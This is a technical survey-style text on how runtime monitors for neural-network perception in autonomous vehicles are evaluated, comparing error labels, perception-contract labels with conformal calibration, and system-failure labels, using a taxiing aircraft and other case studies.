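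Such cases tend to appear among the errors with the highest confidence scores, because a good classifier gives the right answer with high confidence. Traub and colleagues found them when comparing two scores on CIFAR-10. One score had the more accurate classifier and separated errors better, but its AURC was worse because of a few high-confidence errors out of 446. The images in question turned out to be ambiguous or mislabelled.

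The standard classifier in the study by Jaeger and colleagues has an AURC of 0.0056 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. By a rough calculation, a wrong label on the single most trusted image would raise AURC by about 0.001, or 17%. The same wrong label would raise AUGRC, which works out at 0.0049 for this classifier, by 0.0001, or 2%. An evaluator who uses either metric should inspect the most trusted errors by eye before comparing monitors.

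### Images with no true class

An image from an unseen class is always a positive under the error label, because its true class is not among those the network knows. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding such images to tests of error detection, which few studies do. When Jaeger and colleagues test on unseen classes, they remove the misclassified images from known classes, so that the result reflects only how well the monitor finds unseen classes. This test is narrower, since the removed errors would still reach the controller.

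Badly damaged images are harder cases. Guérin and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog, brightened until it is almost unrecognisable, and ask whether it is still a dog. A taxiing aircraft always has a true bucket, but an image taken through a snow-covered lens no longer shows it. A network that guesses among five buckets will be right about one time in five, and under the error label, an alarm on a correct guess counts as a false alarm.

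### Two scores for errors and unseen classes

The image classifiers in these tests can misclassify familiar images, and they always misclassify images from unseen classes. Most evaluations score a monitor separately on these two groups, and the scores can conflict. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a CIFAR-100 classifier. One was better at telling familiar images from handwritten digits, but the other had the lower (better) AURC on familiar images, so neither score alone is enough to choose between them.

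They propose testing on a mixture of familiar and unseen classes, and giving the monitor two scores with a threshold each. One score measures how familiar the input looks, and the other how likely the predicted class is to be right. An output goes through only if it passes both thresholds. From the outputs that go through, the evaluator computes two metrics:

- DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) starts from two shares, the correct outputs among all accepted ones and the accepted correct outputs among all familiar images. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test set.
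- DS-AURC takes coverage as the share of familiar images that go through, and risk as the share of accepted outputs that are wrong or come from an unseen class. Many pairs of thresholds give the same coverage, so the metric takes the lowest risk at each coverage and averages.

When the novel inputs come from unseen classes, the positives are the same as under the error label, so the proposal adds only the second score. That score helps mainly when the unseen classes look very different from the known ones. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, adding a distance-based familiarity score to the largest softmax probability reduced AURC from 0.098 to 0.077 for very different classes and from 0.241 to 0.226 for similar ones.

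Li, Sha and colleagues prove that two scores never do worse than one, because an evaluator can always set one threshold so low that everything passes it. The proof assumes that the evaluator picks thresholds on the test set. In a fairer experiment, they fixed the thresholds on one mixture and tested on another with different unseen classes. The two single scores reached F1 of 24.4% and 24.9%, and the pair reached 26.0%. With the best thresholds for the test mixture, the pair would have reached 31.9%. The second score therefore added about one point, while knowing the best thresholds in advance would have added about six more.

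Under changed conditions, the definition counts every accepted novel input as a failure, even a foggy runway image that the network classifies correctly. The metrics also depend on the mix of familiar and novel inputs, as precision does.

### Errors of unequal consequence

The error label also treats all errors as equal. Suppose an evaluator divides 20 metres of runway width into five 4-metre buckets, with the centre line in the middle of the third. If the aircraft is 1.9 metres to the right of the line and the network places it in the next bucket, which starts at 2 metres, the prediction counts as an error even though the aircraft is only 10 centimetres from that bucket. If the aircraft is at the right edge of the runway and the network places it in the leftmost bucket, that also counts as one error, although the controller will steer the aircraft off the runway.

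Weighting errors by cost is a natural remedy. AUGRC permits it, because Traub and colleagues define the generalised risk for any error function, so a cost in metres or money can replace the count of wrong classes. Work on language models has gone further. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give each question its own cost *L* for a wrong answer, a gain of 1 for a right one and a common cost *C* for an unnecessary refusal. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, then answering is the better choice when

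*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*).

With *C* = 2, a question with *L* = 3 needs a probability of 25%, and one with *L* = 20 needs 86%, so a monitor with a single threshold cannot be right for both. Lei and colleagues prove that two systems with equal accuracy can score differently when costs vary.

The method needs a score for how much a mistake on each question would matter. These scores came from asking language models to compare questions in groups of four and pick the ones where a mistake would matter most and least. For an aircraft, giving each image a fixed score would not work, because the harm also depends on the aircraft's speed. The class label records neither that speed nor the size of the error.

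## Counting errors beyond a contract's bound as the positives

A numerical estimate is almost never exactly right, so an evaluator must decide how large an error is acceptable before calling an estimate in metres wrong. A perception contract sets that limit, and the contract label marks every error beyond it as a positive.

To state this formally, let *x*ₜ be the true state at time step *t* and *x̂*ₜ the perception module's estimate of it. The perception error is the difference

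*e*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *x̂*ₜ,

a vector with one entry for each estimated quantity. The designer fixes a set *E* of allowed errors, and the case is positive when *e*ₜ is outside *E*.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, apply this definition to a taxiing aircraft and call a violation a perception fault. Their set *E* is a box in which the heading estimate can be off by at most 7 degrees and the estimated distance from the centre line by at most 1.3 metres. An estimate that is off by 6.9 degrees and 1.2 metres is therefore negative, while one with a perfect heading that is off by 1.4 metres is positive.

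### Bins and bounds

A classifier that sorts positions into bins also sets a tolerance, but an inconsistent one. Suppose the bins are 1 metre wide. If the aircraft is 0.98 metres from the centre line and the network predicts 1.02 metres, the prediction falls in the next bin and counts as wrong, although it is off by only 4 centimetres. If the aircraft is 0.02 metres from the line and the network predicts 0.98 metres, both values fall in the same bin and the prediction counts as correct, although it is off by 96 centimetres. A contract that allows half a metre of error would reverse both labels.

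If the aircraft is equally likely to be anywhere in its one-metre bin, a 4-centimetre error carries the reading across an edge 4% of the time, a half-metre error does so half the time, and an error of a metre or more always does. Two errors of the same size can therefore get different labels, depending on where in the bin the aircraft is. Narrower bins reduce this effect but also tighten the tolerance, since with 10-centimetre bins every error of 10 centimetres or more counts as wrong.

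### Why the first exit from the set is the positive

The main argument for the contract label comes from how a safety proof uses the bound. Sinha and colleagues use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Their controller makes two plans each time. One pursues the task using the network's estimates. The other is a fallback that relies only on sensors that still work when vision fails, and it must end in a recovery set, the states in which the vehicle can stay safe without vision. For the aircraft, these are the states where it is stopped on the runway. Both plans must begin with the same control input, so the fallback remains available after the controller carries out that input.

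The argument then has three premises:

1. If the error stays in *E* at every step before the fallback starts, the vehicle meets its safety requirement for the whole run. Sinha and colleagues prove this, provided that the planning problem has a solution at the first step and the monitor raises no alarm there.
2. The controller cannot check the error itself, because it does not know the true state, so it needs a monitor to signal that the error has left *E*.
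3. An alarm at the step of the first violation is still in time, because the controller then follows the fallback it planned one step earlier, from an acceptable estimate. The proof does not cover an alarm one step later, because the latest fallback plan then rests on an unacceptable estimate.

The positive is the step at which the first exit from the set occurs, and the alarm is due at that step. The evaluator follows each run until this first violation or the time limit. If a violation occurs and the monitor has not raised an alarm at or before that step, the monitor has missed it. Later violations in the same run do not count, so a run contains at most one positive.

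The first premise requires a safe fallback at every step, and one does not always exist. Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a strip of unsafe ground, such as a busy road, and whose fallback was to land. Their controller kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and switched to a spot on the far side once it found a safe way to get there. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing plan only after vision had failed, had to crash-land on the strip, and even an accurate monitor that raised an alarm at the first violation would not have prevented this.

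### Setting the alarm threshold from recorded faults

Sinha and colleagues used the label to calibrate a monitor for the taxiing aircraft. They trained the perception network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and ran the aircraft at about 5 metres a second in a flight simulator. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 6 metres from the centre line.

Conditions deteriorated in one run out of three, on average. The simulator picked one of seven disturbances, such as darkness, rain, motion blur or snow on the tarmac. The disturbance started 13 to 19 seconds into the run and increased over five seconds to a random severity, from barely visible to almost blinding.

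The monitor's score comes from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its training images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the difference between an image and its reconstruction measures novelty. To turn this novelty score into an alarm for contract violations, Sinha and colleagues adapted conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that derive guarantees from the rank of a new value among recorded ones. The procedure has five steps:

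1. Record 100 runs with the controller and a perfect monitor, which reads the true state from the simulator and starts the fallback at the first violation.
2. From each run, take the score at the stopping step, which is the first violation or the time limit.
3. Keep only the scores from runs that stopped because of a violation. Call their number *n*.
4. In operation, count how many of these *n* scores are higher than the current score. Call this count *k*, and compute *q* = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1). (The full algorithm breaks ties at random.)
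5. Raise an alarm if *q* ≤ 1 − δ, where δ is the risk tolerance that the designer has chosen.

For example, if the recorded runs contain 19 faults and δ is 10%, the monitor raises an alarm when *k* + 1 is at most 18, that is, when the current score is higher than at least two of the 19 recorded scores. If a new fault occurs in conditions like those of the recorded runs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when it is ranked with the recorded scores. The monitor misses the fault only if its score takes one of the two lowest places, so the miss rate is 2/20, or 10%.

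This reasoning holds only if the cases are independent, which is a practical reason to label only the first violation. Consecutive frames in a rainstorm resemble one another, so 300 bad frames from one run are far less informative than one bad frame from each of 300 runs.

### The miss-rate bound

In general, Sinha and colleagues prove that, among runs with a fault,

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + TV.

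The term 1/(*n* + 1) accounts for rounding, since the ranks come in steps of that size. With 30 recorded faults and a δ of 10%, the monitor misses a new fault if the fault's score is among the four lowest of the 31 scores. The true miss rate is 12.9%, and the first two terms of the bound add up to 13.2%.

This term depends on the number of recorded faults. To keep the total miss rate at or below 5%, a designer has to set δ to 5% minus 1/(*n* + 1), which is above zero only with at least 20 faults. A limit of 1% needs at least 100 faults, and one of 0.1% needs at least 1,000. With fewer faults, the procedure raises an alarm on every frame. A third of the simulated runs had a disturbance, so 100 runs could supply roughly 33 faults. If faults occurred in only one run in a thousand, the designer would need about 100,000 runs to collect 100 of them.

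The last term, TV, is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here, the distributions are those of the state, the estimate and the score at the first violation, in the recorded runs and in operation. Sinha and colleagues say that TV cannot be tightly bounded without further assumptions. TV is zero if the weather follows the same distribution in the recorded runs as in operation and the designer records the runs as described in step 1. If the aircraft moved to an airport where a fifth of the first violations came from low sun, which the recorded runs never contained, TV could be 0.2. A bound of 10% would then rise to 30%.

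The calibration bounds the miss rate regardless of the score's quality, so a poor score shows up only as false alarms. If the score had no relation to the perception error, the calibrated monitor in the 19-fault example would still catch 90% of faults, but it would also raise an alarm on about 90% of ordinary frames.

### What happened in 900 test runs

Sinha and colleagues then ran the calibrated monitor 900 times with new draws of the weather. The measured miss rate stayed below the bound at every setting. A false alarm here means that the monitor stopped the aircraft although no fault ever occurred. The false-alarm rate was close to zero for total miss-rate limits as low as 5%. At a limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

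They also simulated what would have happened at that setting if the aircraft had not stopped. In over 80% of the stopped runs, it would have left the runway. Sinha and colleagues attribute the other, unnecessary stops to the imperfect score. But the near-zero false-alarm rate means the monitor rarely stopped runs without a fault, which suggests that most of the unnecessary stops followed real violations from which the aircraft would have recovered by itself. An evaluator using the contract label counts those alarms as hits, while one who counts only system failures as positives counts them as false alarms.

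The disturbances in the test runs came from the same distribution as those in the recorded runs, which favoured the method. The shift term in the bound was therefore zero, and the study does not measure how fast the miss rate rises as that term grows.

### A monitor trained for a chosen bound

The autoencoder does not take the 7-degree and 1.3-metre limits into account. In *Beyond the Norms*, Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) build a monitor for errors beyond a specified bound in any regressor, a model that outputs numbers. The evaluator chooses an error measure and a bound ε, and an output is positive if its error exceeds ε.

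The best possible detector raises an alarm on an input when the probability that the error exceeds the contract's bound ε, given that input, is above some threshold. No detector with the same false-alarm rate can catch more positives. But if this probability is the same for every input, even the best detector does no better than chance. This would happen if the errors came from random noise that was equally strong in every image.

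Nobody knows the true probability, so the monitor has to estimate it:

- It uses the training data to estimate, for each input, how the true value is distributed.
- It draws pairs of possible true values from this distribution and computes the regressor's error for each value.
- A function *h* turns each pair of errors into a number between 0 and 1, and the average over many pairs is the monitor's score.
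- Training adjusts *h* so that the score is low on examples whose error was within ε and high on the others.

If *h* were 1 whenever both errors exceeded ε and 0 otherwise, the score would be the square of the estimated probability, so it would rank inputs in the same order as that probability. Learning *h* instead can partly compensate for mistakes in the estimated distribution.

Altieri and colleagues tested this on eight standard tabular data sets, such as wine and concrete measurements. The learned version raised AUROC by up to about three points over the best simpler version, and most of the gains were smaller than the variation between repetitions. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that learning *h* helps, and no evidence about vision.

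### Moving the bound

Altieri and colleagues repeated every experiment with three values of ε and found that the results changed considerably. They write that each value gives "a fundamentally different detection problem". The table shows results for two of the data sets, with ε in standard deviations of the training data. The last column gives the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 90% of the positives.

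| Data set and monitor | Bound ε | Positives | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (DV-Y-KNIFE) | 0.1 | 87.4% | 0.952 | 13% |
| | 0.3 | 65.2% | 0.873 | 46% |
| | 0.5 | 46.8% | 0.722 | 72% |
| Kin8nm (DV-Y-CG) | 0.6 | 4.2% | 0.786 | 48% |
| | 0.7 | 2.2% | 0.817 | 44% |
| | 0.8 | 1.1% | 0.867 | 33% |

Loosening the bound made errors harder to detect on the wine data and easier on the Kin8nm data, so an evaluator cannot predict the direction of the effect. Moving the bound can also change which monitor is better. On a third data set, naval, two simple monitors had AUROCs of 0.939 and 0.916 at the tightest bound, but 0.888 and 0.952 at the loosest. Only 0.9% of the cases were positive at the loosest bound, and the results varied a lot between repetitions, so this reversal may be partly chance.

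The bound also affects how a taxiing aircraft drives. Sinha and colleagues' controller must keep the aircraft on the runway even if the error is as large as *E* allows. With a limit of 6 metres and an allowed error of 1.3 metres, it has to keep the estimated position within 4.7 metres of the centre line. Allowing 3 metres of error would reduce that distance to 3 metres, but violations would be rarer and the fallback would trigger less often.

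Sinha and colleagues call the bound a hyperparameter, meaning that the designer chooses it. An evaluator could therefore try several bounds and report only the one at which a monitor looks best. Setting the bound from the error that the controller's proof can tolerate, before computing any scores, would prevent this. Reporting results for several bounds, as Altieri and colleagues do, would at least reveal it.

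### Bounds that vary with the state

A single box for the whole runway is the simplest kind of contract. But perception errors often depend on where the vehicle is, and a box wide enough for the worst position is too wide everywhere else. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore sets separate bounds for different states. In a case study on mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, this made the predicted range of the car's positions much smaller than with bounds that depended only on time. A later paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a genetic algorithm to search for the division of states that gives the tightest bounds.

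With such a contract, a 1-metre error can be positive at one end of the runway and negative at the other. The labels also depend more on the network, because retraining it changes its errors and, if engineers refit the bounds, changes those too.

In the contracts that Li and colleagues learn for auto-landing, even the centre of the permitted set comes from data. It is the estimate that the pose estimator typically gives at a state, which may differ from the true state. Suppose the estimator usually reads 0.8 metres too far to the right at some position, and the permitted set has a radius of 0.5 metres. The contract then permits estimates 0.3 to 1.3 metres too far to the right, and an exact estimate is a violation. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by requiring that *E* be symmetric and contain zero.

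Bounds learned from data also determine how common the positives are. If a designer sizes the permitted set to contain 95% of the sampled estimates, the other 5% are positives. If a controller started the fallback at the first violation of such a contract, a vehicle that produced several estimates a second would probably stop within seconds. The first-violation label suits a bound that the network almost never exceeds in normal conditions.

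### Errors close to the bound

Under the contract label, an error of 1.31 metres counts the same as one of 5 metres, while an error of 1.29 metres counts as no error. No monitor can be expected to tell 1.29 from 1.31 metres, so the results depend partly on how many test cases lie near the bound.

Labelling the first violation makes this worse when perception deteriorates gradually. In Sinha and colleagues' simulations, each disturbance took five seconds to reach full strength, so the error is likely to be only slightly over the bound at the first violation, when the image is still fairly clear. A monitor that raises the alarm a second later, on a much larger error, has missed the positive. This strictness is correct for the proof, but a miss in such a test can be either a short delay or a complete failure to detect the error.

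An evaluator could leave out cases within some margin of the bound, which makes the scores less sensitive to small changes in the bound. In a test with gradual disturbances, however, this would remove many of the first violations. Reporting the size of the missed errors alongside the miss rate keeps all the cases and still separates errors just beyond the bound from serious ones.

Outside a simulator, the reference that the evaluator treats as the true state has its own error. Suppose an aircraft's reference position is accurate to half a metre and the bound is 1.3 metres. If the measured error is between 0.8 and 1.8 metres, the true error could be on either side of the bound, so the evaluator cannot label the case with certainty.

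Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, ran into a problem of this kind when landing a small drone on a pad in a laboratory. A camera located the pad, and a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone with fixed cameras in the room, supplied the drone's position as ground truth. They had to combine the two measurements to express the pad's position in room coordinates, but the systems were not synchronised, and the time difference was the main source of the perception error. A drone moving at 1 metre a second covers 5 centimetres, the distance from the centre of their target box to its side, in a twentieth of a second. An evaluator who labelled these errors as faults of the image analysis would mostly be testing whether a monitor can detect a timing problem.

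### Alert limits in aviation

Satellite navigation for aircraft has an older version of the contract label. Before a flight operation, the aviation system fixes an alert limit, the largest tolerable position error for that operation. During the operation, the receiver computes a protection level, an upper bound on its position error that holds with a specified probability even if a fault has gone undetected. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the crew must not rely on the navigation system. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin et al., 2026) derives protection levels for a camera system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from an image of the runway.

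In the terms used here, the protection level is a monitor's score in metres, and the alert limit is its threshold. The alert limit also defines the positives, since a case is positive when the true error exceeds it. A miss is an error above the limit that the system has marked as safe to use. This is the dangerous outcome, and aviation calls it hazardous misleading information. The operation determines the alert limit, so a monitor's designer cannot adjust it to make the monitor look better.

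Aviation also counts misses differently. Bruvik and colleagues bound the joint probability that an error exceeds its limit and the monitor raises no alarm, which is the miss rate multiplied by the prevalence of faults. If a monitor misses 10% of faults, there is one undetected fault per 10,000 landings when faults occur in one landing in 1,000, but one per 100 when they occur in one landing in 10. Sinha and colleagues' bound applies only to runs with a fault, so it does not depend on how often faults occur, but it is not enough on its own to calculate how often the aircraft will be in danger.

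*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the camera system detects faults by checking that its measurements agree with one another. A neural network marks known points of the runway, such as its corners, in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each mark. A solver finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the marks. The system then calculates where the points should appear from that position and orientation, and rejects the result if the marks are too far from the calculated points. The check does not rely on the network's uncertainty estimates alone, because the network can give low uncertainty to badly wrong marks on images unlike its training data.

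This check works worst on the faults that matter most under the contract label. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, and the solver uses them to find three unknowns for position and three for orientation, which leaves only two numbers for checking agreement. If the network moves all four corners in a way that matches the view from a different position, the corners agree perfectly but the estimated position is wrong. Bruvik and colleagues note that faults of this type do more damage to the estimate and are harder to detect than faults that break the runway's shape. Without restrictions on the possible faults, the protection level would be infinite, so they assume a fixed list of fault types and calculate the risk for each. The guarantee depends on that list, much as the calibrated threshold for the taxiing aircraft depends on the recorded disturbances.

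*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores one driving monitor against two error labels, one of which covers only errors that require the monitor to intervene. It argues that an ideal monitor would raise an alarm only for those errors, because a monitor should increase safety without reducing availability. A fixed bound such as Sinha and colleagues' cannot identify them, because a 1.4-metre error violates it whether the aircraft is on the centre line or half a metre from the runway's edge.

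## Counting errors that lead to system failure as the positives

An evaluator can also label cases by what happens to the aircraft, regardless of the size of the error. Under the system-failure label, a case is positive if the whole system, continuing from its current state without intervention, later breaks its safety requirement.

Chakraborty and colleagues define a positive for any robot that steers by camera. Let *O* be the set of failure states, which on their simulated runway KMWH are all positions 10 metres or more from the centre line. If the aircraft starts in state *x*, with the vision-based controller steering throughout, and enters *O* at any time in the next *T* seconds, then *x* is unsafe and any image the camera takes from *x* is a positive.

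The definition includes a time limit *T*, 10 seconds in this study, but not TaxiNet's estimate or its error. The drifting aircraft in the first section's example, with its unnoticed heading error of 10 degrees, takes 11.5 seconds to get from the centre line to the distance limit. The image from the centre line is therefore a negative, while an image taken two seconds later is a positive.

### Computing the label with a reachable tube

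Control engineers call the set of all unsafe states the backward reachable tube. The obvious way to find it is to simulate a run from every state, but the simulator would have to render a new image at each step. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that a million runs of 6 seconds each would take about 70 days. Their method takes about 15 hours:

1. Sample about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover.
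2. Render one image for each, pass it through TaxiNet, and record the steering command that results.
3. Let *l*(*x*) be the signed distance to failure, here 10 − |cross-track error|, which is negative off the runway.
4. Find *V*(*x*), the smallest value of *l* that the aircraft will reach within the time limit.
5. Label the state positive if *V*(*x*) is zero or less.

The saving comes from step 4. Over a short time Δ, the value obeys

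*V*(*x*, *t*) ≈ min { *l*(*x*), *V*(*x′*, *t* + Δ) },

where *x′* is the state to which the recorded command takes the aircraft. Working backwards from the time limit, each state reuses the value of the state that follows it, so no full run is necessary. Chakraborty and colleagues train a neural network to satisfy the continuous-time version of this equation. The labels are therefore approximate. Their main check is that the failures look like those from an earlier calculation on a grid, which is weaker than comparing individual labels with simulated runs.

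That earlier calculation, by Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found that from certain positions in the morning, the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to hit this failure once. The aircraft taxied normally when they covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, and also at night, when the strip was too dark to see. Whether the same state counted as a positive therefore depended on the time of day.

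### Large errors without harm, small errors with it

Chakraborty and colleagues then labelled the states a second way, as positive whenever TaxiNet's prediction error exceeded 0.45. They give no unit for this threshold, although TaxiNet's errors come in both metres and degrees. The two labels disagreed for some states. The aircraft stayed on the runway from some states where the error was above the threshold, probably because the controller made up for the error along the way, and left the runway from others where the error was below it. The mismatch remained at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6.

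They conclude that prediction errors may be a poor guide to system failures. Their evidence is a plot of the two sets of labels for one environment, with one example trajectory for each kind of disagreement. They do not count the states on which the labels disagree, so the plot shows that both kinds of disagreement occur, but not how common they are. They also trained a detector on the error labels and report that it showed the same problem, but omit its results for brevity.

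### Would a proven bound have the same problem?

The states with small errors matter most for the contract label, because an evaluator who uses it would not expect an alarm there. But 0.45 was not a contract bound. Suppose instead that someone had proved the controller safe from state *x* for every sequence of errors inside a set *E*. An aircraft that started at *x* and left the runway must then have had an error outside *E* before it left. A small error in the current image can still precede a failure, in three ways:

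- A larger error comes later. The error label judges one image, while the tube covers the next ten seconds, and a misleading strip may come into view during that time.
- The threshold is too loose. If errors below 0.45 are enough to push the aircraft off the runway, a proof would require a tighter bound.
- The aircraft is already lost, and no estimate could save it.

A system can fail even when its perception is perfect. Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube (the set of states that lead to failure) for a perfect network, whose estimates always equal the true state. It was smaller than the real network's tube but not empty. For instance, an aircraft 10 centimetres inside the limit and pointing 28 degrees outwards crosses the limit in about 0.04 seconds, whatever the network estimates. The system-failure label makes the image from this state a positive even if the perception error is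 zero. A contract proof does not cover such a state because it assumes a start from which safe control is possible. An evaluator who wants only the failures caused by perception can subtract the perfect network's tube from the real network's.

Chakraborty and colleagues plot the aircraft's path in their example but not the errors along it, so we cannot tell which of the three explanations applies. Their comparison shows that a threshold chosen without a proof predicts failure badly, but not that a monitor for contract violations would miss a failure. If the aircraft starts from a state that the proof covers, a perfect monitor for contract violations would raise its alarm before the aircraft left the runway.

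The two labels do differ in when they require the alarm. The system-failure label requires it as soon as the aircraft is on course to fail, which can be seconds before the first violation. Those seconds matter when the fallback is slow, and the one described earlier needs 20 seconds to stop the aircraft, twice the tube's time limit.

### Why contract labels count some harmless errors

The aircraft is safe if every error stays inside the contract bound, but it may also be safe when an error goes outside it. This is because the proof has to hold for the worst possible sequence of errors, and real errors are seldom that bad. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres to the right of the line and the network estimates 4 metres. This error violates a bound of 1.3 metres, but the controller still steers left, though more sharply than it should. In the simulations of Sinha and colleagues, fewer than a fifth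 of all stops were unnecessary, and most of those were probably caused by errors of this kind.

*RTAMT* (2025), which presents a tool for checking formal requirements while a robot runs, likewise notes that a subsystem failure does not always cause a system failure. Its example perception requirement therefore tolerates errors that last less than a set time.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives a condition on perception that is both necessary and sufficient for safety. Its example is a simplified taxiing aircraft that must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and 35 degrees of its direction. The paper divides the taxiway into left, middle and right strips and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine possible estimates. The controller can command the aircraft to go straight,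 turn left or turn right. An algorithm searches the model of the controller and the aircraft, without the perception network, for all sequences of true states and estimates that end in failure. Excluding these sequences leaves the weakest assumption, and the system is safe if and only if its perception module satisfies that assumption.

The result shows how much the harm of a wrong estimate depends on the aircraft's position. When the aircraft is in the middle strip and pointing straight ahead, none of the nine estimates leads to a failure at the next step. Two of the eight wrong ones produce the right command, because the controller goes straight on when the estimate places the aircraft on one side and already pointing back towards the middle. When the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right, only the three estimates that make the controller turn left are safe, and two of those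 are wrong. Counting every wrong estimate as a positive would treat the harmless errors the same as those that lead to failure.

Checking this condition requires the true state, so it is more useful to an evaluator than to a monitor. Păsăreanu and colleagues also derive a version that uses only the estimates. It is stricter because it must rule out every sequence of estimates that could be dangerous in some true state. When they modelled the aircraft with error rates measured on 11,108 images, the probability of violating this version approached 1 as the run grew longer.

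### A detector trained on the label

Chakraborty and colleagues use the tube both to train a monitor and to evaluate one. They labelled 240,000 images from three runways, taken in the morning and at night, and trained an image classifier to predict the label. They then tested the classifier on evening images from the same runways and from two new ones.

An alarm threshold at a probability of 50% already gave a high detection rate, but Chakraborty and colleagues wanted a guaranteed 99.5%. They therefore set the threshold from the scores of positives in a separate calibration set, much as Sinha and colleagues did. This lowered the threshold to 1.9%. The guarantee holds for images like those in the calibration set, which included none from the evening or the new runways, so they calibrated a third time with images from the test conditions.

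| Threshold | Detection rate, mean | Accuracy, mean | Detection rate, KSFO (clear) | Accuracy, KSFO (clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, uncalibrated | 98.0% | 94.3% | 99.4% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated on morning and night images | 99.2% | 89.8% | 99.9% | 72.3% |
| Recalibrated on test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 99.9% | 67.0% |

At KSFO, one of the new runways, the detector misjudged 33% of the images after recalibration. It missed almost no positives, so nearly all of these errors were false alarms. An aircraft with this monitor would repeatedly slow down for no reason.

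The mean accuracies also don't show how often false alarms occur. In one test case on KMWH, the tube filled 25.75% of the state space. If a quarter of the test images in that case were positives, the false-alarm rate under clear skies was about 6% before calibration and 13% after the first calibration.

The detector's mistakes clustered along the boundary of the tube, where two nearly identical images can have opposite labels. Contract labels have the same problem near their bound. The table shows that a classifier can learn the label, but the study gives no detection rates for other monitors on these labels, so it does not show whether the classifier outperforms them.

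An alarm on a positive does not always prevent the failure either. With the detector and the slowing fallback in place, the tube of states that lead off the runway at KMWH shrank from 25.75% to 14.83% of the state space, so more than half of the original states still led to failure.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Detection rate and false-alarm rate give every positive the same weight and every negative the same weight. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) instead score what happens to the system after each output. (Guerin also led the perfect-detector experiment described earlier.) The evaluator defines two rewards for each moment, one for safety and one for progress with the mission. The rewards that follow from an output on input *x* add up to a safety return *S*(*x*) and a mission return *M*(*x*).

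The evaluator computes these returns for the perception module alone, for the module with its monitor, and for a perfect module. Averaging over all test inputs gives three metrics:

- Safety gain = mean of *S*(with monitor) − *S*(module alone). This is the hazard that the monitor removes.
- Residual hazard = mean of *S*(perfect module) − *S*(with monitor). This is the hazard that remains.
- Availability cost = mean of *M*(module alone) − *M*(with monitor). This is the progress lost because of the monitor.

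Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the module alone, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same cases.

With error labels, the safety return can simply be 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. With prevalence *p*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*, the safety gain is then *pD*, the residual hazard is *p*(1 − *D*) and the availability cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. For the invented test of 10,000 images in the first section, these are 0.009, 0.001 and 0.0495. The new metrics add information beyond *p*, *D* and *F* only when the returns describe what the vehicle does.

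Guerin and colleagues show the difference in a driving simulator. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and the car brakes when its object detector finds a pedestrian in the area ahead. The monitor stops the car when image contrast is too low or when detections jump implausibly between frames. Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times, with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and shifted pixels, and scored the same monitor twice. The first scoring used the simple returns above, with the object detector's errors as the positives. In the second, a collision reduced the safety return, and each frame in which the car stood still reduced the mission return.

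| Scoring | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored on errors, but when scored on accidents, it prevented half of them and cut driving time by 80%. Accidents happened in about eight runs (15%), so the monitor prevented roughly four, which is too few to estimate its benefit precisely.

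Availability cost jumps because the car loses only one frame per false alarm in the first scoring, while in the second it stops at once and stays stopped until the run ends. A single early false alarm can therefore take up most of the 220 frames. A real car could drive on after a false alarm, so the 0.800 probably overstates the availability cost, but the 0.065 leaves out the time spent stationary.

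A false alarm can also make the system less safe. In another of their tests, a drone picks an emergency landing spot from a camera image and the monitor rejects spots that look dangerous. If it rejects a good spot and no other is available, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is. Scoring the monitor on its decisions about individual spots gave a safety gain of 0.805, but scoring the spot where the drone landed gave 0.108. A wrong rejection can make the safety gain negative for a particular image, whereas a detection rate cannot be negative.

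### What the label depends on

Of the four labels, the system-failure label is closest to what passengers care about, but it applies only to a specific version of the whole system. Anything that changes how the aircraft moves can change an image's label, even if TaxiNet's estimate for that image stays the same.

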